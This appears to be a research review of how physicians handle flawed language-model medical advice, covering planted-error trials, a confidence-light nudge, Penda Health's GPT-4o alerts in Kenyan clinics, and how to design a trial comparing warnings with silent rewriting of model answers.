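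The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations for six cases. The other half saw recommendations for the same cases, but with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three. Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had seen the errors.

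| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was twice as large, about 28 points on the reasoning score. The loss was smaller than that if the errors also made physicians distrust the sound advice. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so those who read a flawed recommendation probably lost more.

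The trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. Some of the physicians who got a flawed case wrong might have got it wrong alone, and lost only the help that a sound recommendation would have given them. However, bad advice can be worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect advice reduced accuracy well below the unaided baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

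Experience gives clinicians some protection against flawed advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A specialist who asks a language model about another field is probably closer to the inexperienced group, however senior she is.

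### Errors in drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated a more routine task, answering patient messages. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

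The 20 physicians each received four faulty drafts and missed 66.6% of them on average, so about 53 of the 80 would have reached patients uncorrected. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Physicians' confidence in the drafts was therefore a poor guide to whether they had checked them well.

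Without a warning, the physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts, a little less than the 40% that the worked model assumed. The difference matters for silent revision, because an unaided reader is the last check on any error the reviser introduces. In that model, at a hazard rate of 8%, clinicians who caught a third of the new hazards would accept 6.1 per 1,000 answers instead of 5.5.

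### Why fluent text is hard to check

A doctor reviewing a drafted reply to a patient can approve the dose it gives without looking it up, which she would have to do if she were writing the reply herself. If the draft omits a necessary instruction, nothing in the text reminds her to add it.

Clumsy or hesitant writing can also be a clue that a human author is unsure. A language model can write equally smoothly whether its advice is right or wrong, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap." *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would have to present the same errors in both polished and awkward prose. The trials above show that doctors miss errors in fluent text, but not how much the fluency contributes.

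Silent revision could remove another clue that the model has made a mistake. Suppose the model's first answer about the woman on warfarin lists her medicines correctly but recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. An attentive doctor might notice the conflict. If the reviser substitutes nitrofurantoin but gets the dose wrong, that conflict disappears, and the doctor has no earlier version to compare. She would have to check the dose against an outside source, with no reason to suspect that sentence more than any other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. If the revised sentence were marked, she would at least know which part of the answer to check.

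### A colored light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician judged six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a nudge, a cue meant to influence a decision without restricting it.

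The nudge had two parts, which appeared when a physician opened the recommendation. At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below that, beside the recommendation, were a numerical rating and a colored light specific to the case. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers planned to set the color. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light:

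- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests
- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%, and still with a standard notice that AI can make mistakes

The three models together acted as a checker, and the light was a passive alert. It appeared with every recommendation, including the sound ones, unlike an ordinary warning.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that a passive warning about a language model's advice can improve physicians' decisions, although the true effect could be small.

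The 7.6 points can't be compared directly with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial to show that the nudge recovers about half of the damage. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and their registrations describe different scoring. The top diagnosis was worth at most 2 points in the first trial's plan and up to 18 in the second's, according to a copy of the second registration published by Syfrah (2026), so choosing the right diagnosis counted for much more in the second trial.

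### Better judgment or more suspicion

The nudge may have raised scores by making physicians better at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones, or by making them more suspicious of all recommendations. When half of the advice is wrong, general suspicion can raise the average score, because each flawed recommendation a physician rejects makes up for a sound one she also rejects.

The 7.6-point figure is an average over flawed and sound recommendations, so it fits either explanation. The table shows three hypothetical ways the trial could have produced that average, and what each would mean where errors are rarer.

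| Change in score on flawed advice | Change in score on sound advice | Average change in the trial | Average change if 8% of advice is flawed | Average change if 1% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.0 | −4.7 |

The first row could occur if green lights encouraged physicians to accept good advice as much as red lights discouraged them from accepting bad advice. In the third row, the same nudge does harm in ordinary use. A loss of 1.5 points on good advice would cancel the benefit at a hazard rate of 8%, and a loss of less than 0.2 points would cancel it at 1%. A trial of this size could not rule out such small losses. They would matter because the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study already left out much of the correct advice they received.

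The two parts of the nudge probably worked differently. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could change how much physicians trusted ChatGPT overall but could not help them tell a flawed recommendation from a sound one. The rating and the light could do that, but only if the three models rated the flawed advice lower. Every physician in the nudge group saw both parts, so the comparison can't show which part raised the scores.

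The light may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations in which people had planted the errors. In a hospital, it would be rating its own errors, and the other two models might share some of them, as Ghafouri's checkers did. The threshold for green is also a weakness, because if the models seldom report complete confidence, most sound answers will get an orange light and doctors will learn little from it.

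### Sources, explanations and the order of presentation

Citing sources is a common way to help a doctor judge an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer. The researchers then examined the questions on which a physician's own answer had differed from the model's.

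| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted the model's incorrect answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians accepted 65% of incorrect answers with a supporting source, compared with 8% without one. The gap between their acceptance of correct and incorrect answers shrank from 26 percentage points to 12. Physicians therefore trusted answers with supporting sources more but were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, the reverse of what a warning should achieve. The comparison was not randomized, since it depended on the ratings, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support in its sources.

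The result complicates the earlier suggestion that a warning should include the evidence needed to check it. A medication list entry for warfarin is enough to confirm that the patient takes it. But a guideline citation may only make a claim look well founded, and if the warning is false, the citation could lead the doctor to drop good advice.

Explanations also do not reliably protect clinicians from flawed advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. Presumably an explanation for a wrong answer helps only if the clinician can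 see what is wrong with it, which is harder when the explanation is plausible.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians tended to defer more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. For physicians, a language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect when the explanations came first. Software could ask a doctor for her own view before it displays the answer, but this would take time in every case, and it would suit second opinions better than questions she asks because she doesn't know the answer. A quicker measure would be to put a warning above the answer rather than below it, though this is an inference from the experiment, which concerned the recommendation, not warnings.

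These experiments all used only clinicians, except the Columbia research, which also included laypeople. The experiments tested ratings, sources and explanations attached to an unchanged answer. Their results do not apply directly to highlighting a doubtful sentence or showing a revision beside the original, because both direct attention to particular words.

The interviews by Rahdari and colleagues suggest how clinicians would receive such displays. The researchers designed 14 variations of an interface, with and without numbers and with static or interactive layouts. Clinicians disliked probabilistic language and layered screens, and they engaged more critically with the model's reasoning when they could inspect it in a visual layout. This counts against hiding the original text behind a click, though doing so would save space. But the researchers did not measure how many errors clinicians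 caught, and a display clinicians dislike may still help them. The light in Qazi and colleagues' trial came with the kind of number these clinicians disliked.

### From six cases to the thousandth warning

All these experiments simplify the doctor's work. Most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A written case presents the relevant findings together, which may make an error easier to spot than in a long health record. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat a test or consult a colleague, and has more reason to be careful. The percentages could therefore overstate or understate how many errors doctors catch in practice.

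The high rate of planted errors probably made physicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. Half of the recommendations in the nudge trial were flawed, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment and 22% of the drafted messages, compared with 7.8% of answers in the Kenyan review. People who have just found one error probably look harder for the next. A clinician who has read fifty sound answers in a row has less reason to keep checking and may miss a larger share of errors than these physicians did.

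A checker's warnings are also more likely to be correct when errors are frequent, and the students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment ignored far fewer alarms when most were true. The nudge trial may therefore have tested its light in conditions where people still take warnings seriously.

Six cases in a single session are also too few to reveal alert fatigue. If the two groups were equal in size, the 36 physicians with the nudge saw at most 216 lights in total. A doctor who asked a model 20 questions a day would see that many in 11 working days and 1,000 in ten weeks. By then she would have learned how often a red light meant a real problem, and she might have stopped looking at the lights. Response to the alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, described earlier, fell by almost a third over 36 weeks, and a 75-minute experiment could not detect a decline that slow.

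## Warnings from a language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used warnings from a language model in the care of real patients for months at a time. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o and displays the reply. In 2024 it gave advice when a clinical officer asked for it. Since 2025 it has run automatically and warned about the clinical officer's own plan. Neither version includes a component that checks GPT-4o's replies. The later results therefore concern warnings about a clinician's decisions and apply only indirectly to warnings about a model's answer.

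### Advice on request

With the 2024 version, a clinical officer clicked a button during the visit and received several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. In the review described earlier, physicians checked 1,469 of these answers and found harmful recommendations in 115, of which 67 reached the final notes in whole or in part. The most common faults were suggesting an unsuitable drug (54 answers) and leaving out an important possible diagnosis (37).

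The advice also made some plans safer. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the notes as they stood before the clinical officer asked for advice. After the advice, clinical officers removed or reduced the risk in 118 of them. But according to Agweyu and colleagues, they acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the beneficial ones. The 22% matches 118 out of all 547 notes, including some for which the advice was no help. In the 480 cases where the model gave helpful guidance, the share is about 25% (118 of 480), still well below 58%.

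Part of the gap may come from what counts as following advice. An audit of the 37 answers with major safety concerns found that most of the faults were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinical officer had already chosen. An officer could follow such advice by leaving her notes unchanged, whereas following good advice usually required a change. Clinical officers made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of visits, so a tendency to leave notes unchanged could produce much of the gap.

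Even so, these records support putting a safeguard on the advice itself. The clinical officers were the only check on GPT-4o, and they accepted more than half of its harmful recommendations. With the worked model's illustrative values for the checker, the warning and the reviser, warnings would reduce the 67 accepted hazards to about 48, and silent revision to about 27. The checker would also flag about 135 sound answers. These estimates are probably optimistic, because many of the faults were omissions, which checkers often miss in bench tests.

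Penda's quality team searched follow-up records and incident reports and found no adverse outcomes from the harmful recommendations. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were only 67 cases. If such a recommendation injured one patient in 50, there would be about a one in four chance of no injuries among 67 patients. Judgments of harm also varied. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes an earlier internal audit in which Penda's staff found no harmful answers among 100. At the later reviewers' rate they would have found about eight, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

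Some errors came from unfamiliarity with local practice. GPT-4o read "FGC", the clinical officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 meters. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, gathered the views of 42 Penda staff. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study's finding that clinicians lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit local conditions, and think this helps explain why clinicians ignored so much good advice.

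### A traffic light for the clinician's plan

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. The clinical officer now decides first, and GPT-4o looks for mistakes in what she has written. A check starts when she types in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and then moves to another part of the screen. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, and the model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

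| Color | Meaning | What the clinical officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

Yellow is therefore a passive alert, and red is an interruptive one. Older systems also tiered their alerts, but they gave each drug pair a fixed severity, whereas GPT-4o assigns a severity for each patient. In one case, a clinical officer prescribed the antimicrobial metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhea, although a stool test had found no parasites. A red alert recommended stopping the drug, and she removed it. She could also have acknowledged the alert and kept the prescription.

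A yellow alert can also lead to a serious diagnosis. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described seeing a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow message advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

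Penda had first considered running the checks only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. Replies had to be fast for the same reason. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, replies slowed so much that engineers had to rework the software, which brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda also judged a fast reply more useful than a slower model's better reasoning.

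Penda set the alert thresholds through examples in the prompt, which also contains a summary of clinical guidelines and facts about its clinics. The examples make missing vital signs a red alert, since a diagnosis may depend on them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but to meet them all, clinical officers would have had to take far longer histories than they normally did, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives another example, alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. The right threshold therefore depended on what clinicians could realistically do as well as on the danger to the patient.

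Testing also exposed a loop of repeated pop-ups. A clinical officer might be halfway through her notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. When she clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated her incomplete notes as finished and sent them to GPT-4o, which could produce another red alert. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a check. A safeguard that checked a model's answer while the model was still writing it could similarly flag advice as missing when the model had not reached it yet.

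### Coaching and the "left in red" rate

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. For the others it used silent running, in which GPT-4o assessed their notes and the software logged the colors without showing them. This let the researchers compare the alerts one group saw with those the other would have seen.

Penda's main measure of response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red. If a clinical officer corrects the problem, the software runs another check, which will probably return yellow or green. A visit stays red if the officer never saw the alert, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed. In the comparison group, the rate shows the share of visits that would end in red without warnings.

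At first the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Clinical officers received their own "left in red" rates and their rankings among their peers, which surprised many of them. Managers praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

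Coaching was probably not the only cause. During the first month the software was slow and did not display red alerts reliably, so clinicians could not have seen some of the warnings they appeared to ignore. Other warnings came too late because some clinical officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Coaches asked them to write during the visit instead. The rate fell from 20% to zero for clinicians at the 10th percentile, but not everyone responded, and those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end.

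The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45 and 50% in the comparison group. The researchers conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid a red rating from GPT-4o, since those with the tool wrote longer notes. But the share also fell when only the treatment category was counted, so fuller notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

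This improvement is the opposite of what alert fatigue would produce. But the study lasted only 11 weeks, with coaching in the last seven, and does not show whether the improvement would continue without coaching.

A low "left in red" rate is valuable only if the red alerts point to real problems. To test whether they do, the researchers compared the final color with independent physicians' ratings of the same visits.

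| Share of visits with an error | Final check red | Final check yellow | Final check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colors were informative about errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, but errors in tests were about equally common whatever the color. Physicians also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green, so the checkmark did not reliably mean that the treatment was right. These figures are approximate because pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29).

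### Fewer errors and longer visits

The ratings came from 108 physicians, who assessed 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the relative reduction in errors among clinicians who had it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | Period with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
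| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

During the coaching period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Without coaching, and with less reliable software, the effect on diagnosis and treatment was too small to distinguish from chance.

The paper's headline count for the whole study is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The paper lists 20,589 visits in the group with the tool and OpenAI's account lists 20,859, so someone probably swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

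A more serious limitation is that the physicians saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. That is a considerable difference in a busy clinic, and Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

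OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and had an interest in a good result, funded the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much that interest could have affected the findings, but an independent test was still desirable.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. Two of the reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician was in the comparison group. The software had logged several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely, but did not show them to the clinician. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Red alerts had recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's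 breathing, but this was during the first month, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinician saw them. Nobody can know whether a visible alert would have saved either patient, but the first case shows that an urgent warning can go unread until after a patient dies if alerts are logged without being shown.

### A trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial of the automatic version at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because a clinician who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating a patient assigned to go without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, was an author of this paper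 and of the two earlier studies, but six outside family physicians judged the outcomes.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

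The raw percentages slightly favor working without the tool, while the adjusted figure favors using it. This can happen because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or slight harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and one of them told NPR that detecting a realistic difference would take about 139,000 patients.

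The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, with clearer results. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Better plans may have had little effect on treatment failure because about 98% of patients in each group avoided it. But the trial also found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

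Two features of the trial may have narrowed the difference between the groups. It began four days after the previous study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably just spent weeks using the tool and could still apply what they had learned. The researchers also added no incentives or other measures to encourage its use. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the earlier study visits with the tool had been more than three minutes longer. Perhaps clinicians spent less time on the alerts when nobody was urging them to, though the two studies may have measured time differently.

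### Sound warnings that clinicians only partly followed

The six physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They rated another 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and did not follow the other 232. The physicians considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

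Accurate warnings can therefore still fail to change a decision, and partial compliance led to more unjustified decisions than complete disregard did. Even if the physicians objected to all 232 decisions not to follow an alert and all 195 cases of full compliance, 289 of the 573 decisions to partly follow an alert would still be unjustified. If they approved of full compliance, that number rises to at least 484. Most of these decisions would have counted as successes in a log that recorded only whether the clinician changed something after an alert.

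Partial compliance is understandable when an alert contains several recommendations. In an example from the earlier study, a red alert about a child's untreated anemia listed four: reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause, consider iron tests and add the anemia to the treatment plan. The clinical officer added the diagnosis, but the published part of her final note contains no new tests. Clinicians might respond more fully to a warning that recommended one action or gave each action its own checkbox, but none of the Kenyan studies tested this.

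The 71.6% may also overstate how often clinicians were wrong. The physicians judged from written records, while the clinical officer saw the patient and may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or that a symptom had passed. Advice can also be "safe and appropriate" without being useful, because it may tell the clinician nothing new. Njeri told NPR that she found the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, though that is only one clinician's impression.

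Clinicians nevertheless followed at least part of 77% of these alerts, far more than is usual for older, rule-based alerts. The newer alerts' greater accuracy probably explains some of the difference. Clinical officers also have less training than physicians and may learn more from an alert; Ancker and colleagues suspected the same of nurse practitioners. The figures were also measured differently. Physicians compared the advice with the notes to produce the Kenyan figure, while the figures for older alerts come from clicks.

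The 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts are a reason to let clinicians override even a generally accurate system. A red alert interrupts the clinical officer and presents its advice as critical to the patient's safety, so clinicians may be more likely to follow harmful advice in a red alert than the same advice in a page of optional suggestions. Coaching could make this worse if it rewards clinicians only for clearing red alerts. Penda's measure counts a visit as ending in red even when the clinical officer rightly rejected a bad alert, so a hospital that copied the measure would also need to review a sample of rejected alerts.

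## How to test a warning design against a rewriting design

The Kenyan studies and the trial of the colored light beside ChatGPT's advice compared warnings with no warnings. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see a language model's answers either with warnings or after rewriting. Wu and colleagues tested rewriting by a second model, but only on stored cases. A hospital choosing between the two designs must therefore combine results from studies with different models, checkers and patients, or run its own comparison.

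A fair comparison changes only what the clinician sees, so the same model should draft every answer and the same checker should inspect it. Otherwise, the effect of a better checker could be mistaken for the effect of warning or rewriting, much as longer-range radar may have made automatic braking look more effective than it was in the General Motors cars. The threshold for acting on a possible hazard is harder to choose. Using the same threshold for both designs isolates the effect of warning or rewriting, but in the worked model rewriting required stronger evidence of a hazard than warning did. A team could find the best threshold for each design on stored cases, then test each design at that threshold.

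### What to count

The easiest measure is the number of hazards in the answers shown, because researchers can count them without involving any clinicians. But this measure favors rewriting. A hazard left in an answer with a warning still counts, even if every clinician heeds the warning, while each successful rewrite lowers the total. With the worked model's values and a hazard rate of 2%, researchers using this measure would choose rewriting even though warning is the better design.

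| Per 1,000 answers | No safeguard | Warning | Silent revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the answers shown | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.4 |
| Hazards in the final decisions | 12.0 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Warnings displayed | 0 | 116 | 0 |
| Answers rewritten | 0 | 0 | 116 |

Clinicians are shown almost a quarter fewer hazards with silent revision than with warnings, but more hazards end up in their decisions. The two measures favor different designs at every hazard rate between 1.4% and 2.3%. Warning scores no better than having no safeguard on the count of hazards shown, so revision scores better on that measure whenever it removes more hazards than it adds.

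A trial should count hazards in the final decision, such as the order the clinician signs. Reviewers have to judge the whole plan, because a rewrite can remove the flagged hazard and introduce another. They should not know which design the clinician used, so someone has to strip any alert text from the notes first. Even then, reviewers may mistake fuller notes for better care.

Sound content lost is the number of necessary actions in the model's draft that are missing later. If researchers look for them only in the answer shown, the test is biased toward warnings, because a warning can't delete anything from the answer. But a warning can lead the doctor to drop good advice, so researchers should check the final plan too. They also need a list of necessary actions for each case, which takes a lot of expert work. Wu and colleagues collected 12,747 expert ratings for 100 cases.

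Alerts per 100 cases is a rough measure of the burden on clinicians. Silent revision scores zero even though it intervenes as often as the warning design, so researchers should also report rewrites per 100 cases. A low alert count can also mean that the checker misses many hazards. Positive predictive value can mislead too, because a developer can raise it by flagging only hazards that clinicians would have noticed anyway. A more useful figure would be the share of flags that point to hazardous advice that clinicians accept when they see no warning.

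Reviewers should judge whether each override was justified. They should also judge each case in which a clinician followed a warning, because following a false warning is a mistake too. Silent rewriting produces no overrides because clinicians can't see the changes. If the rewriting is visible, restoring the original text counts as an override.

Time is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to record. A doctor may finish sooner because the answer was clear or because she didn't check it. The average can also stay the same when some consultations get longer. In the Kenyan trial of patient outcomes, Agweyu and colleagues found the same median time in both groups, but the shortest quarter of consultations took up to 7 minutes without the tool and up to 8 with it.

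### Why preference is a poor substitute for safety

Asking clinicians which answers they prefer would be much cheaper than judging their decisions, but models that clinicians often prefer can still have high failure rates for harm and accuracy. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues reported this in *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. In 18,685 judgments, 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries compared answers from two models without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for unsafe, misleading or inadequate content.

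*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 26,804 judgments and published rates for 12 models. The table shows the three most preferred models and the two least preferred.

| Model | Preference rank | Negative scores for harmlessness | Negative scores for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
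| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred of the 12 models had the highest rate of harmful answers. Across all 12, the rank correlation between preference and harm is close to zero. The paper's chart gives −0.64, which doesn't match the published rates, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. The rates are also not a fair safety ranking, because the models answered different questions and some had to interpret images of heart tracings.

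Length, clarity and completeness explained clinicians' choices slightly better than harm and accuracy scores did. Elhassan and colleagues count completeness as a surface feature, but omitting advice can be hazardous, so clinicians may have cared more about safety than this comparison suggests.

A reviser may produce smooth, well-organized text, and clinicians could prefer its answers even when its changes had made them worse. A trial should still ask about preference, because clinicians may stop using a tool they dislike, but it should report preference separately from safety. It should also report hazards by type of case. Clinicians gave negative scores for harm or accuracy to 89.9% of answers about heart tracings and to almost none in general surgery. With differences that large, rewriting could be better in one specialty and warning in another.

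### Testing before the trial

A team can estimate most of the worked model's quantities before it changes what any doctor sees. It can start by replaying stored questions, such as the consultations that Wu and colleagues used. Each design receives the same drafts, and physicians judge the drafts, the flags and the rewrites. From these judgments, the team can estimate the checker's sensitivity and false-positive rate and how often rewriting removes or creates a hazard, but not how clinicians respond.

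To learn that, the team can give clinicians written cases with planted errors, as in the experiments described earlier. The cases should include sound answers that the checker wrongly flagged and rewrites that introduced an error, or the test will measure only the benefits of each design. Errors should also be rarer than in those experiments. Such experiments can compare more than two designs. Ahn's *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* describes a Korean trial with three groups of physicians, one of which received AI support with its rationale.

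Running the tool silently, as Penda did for its comparison group, then gives the real hazard rate and the number of flags on ordinary cases. According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, NYU Langone Health runs new tools in the background for months, then shows live alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. The hospital found that clinicians dismissed one tool's alerts less often once the first screen showed how the tool had weighed the evidence. A team should make improvements like this before the trial, so that it doesn't compare a poor warning with a polished rewrite.

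For a rewriting design, the log should keep each rewrite beside the original advice. Someone also has to read urgent flags promptly, because the doctor can't see them.

### A trial with four groups

| Group | What the clinician sees when the checker flags an answer |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | The original answer |
| Warning | The original answer, with the hazard marked and a reason |
| Silent revision | Only the new answer |
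| Visible revision | The new answer, the old text struck through and a reason |

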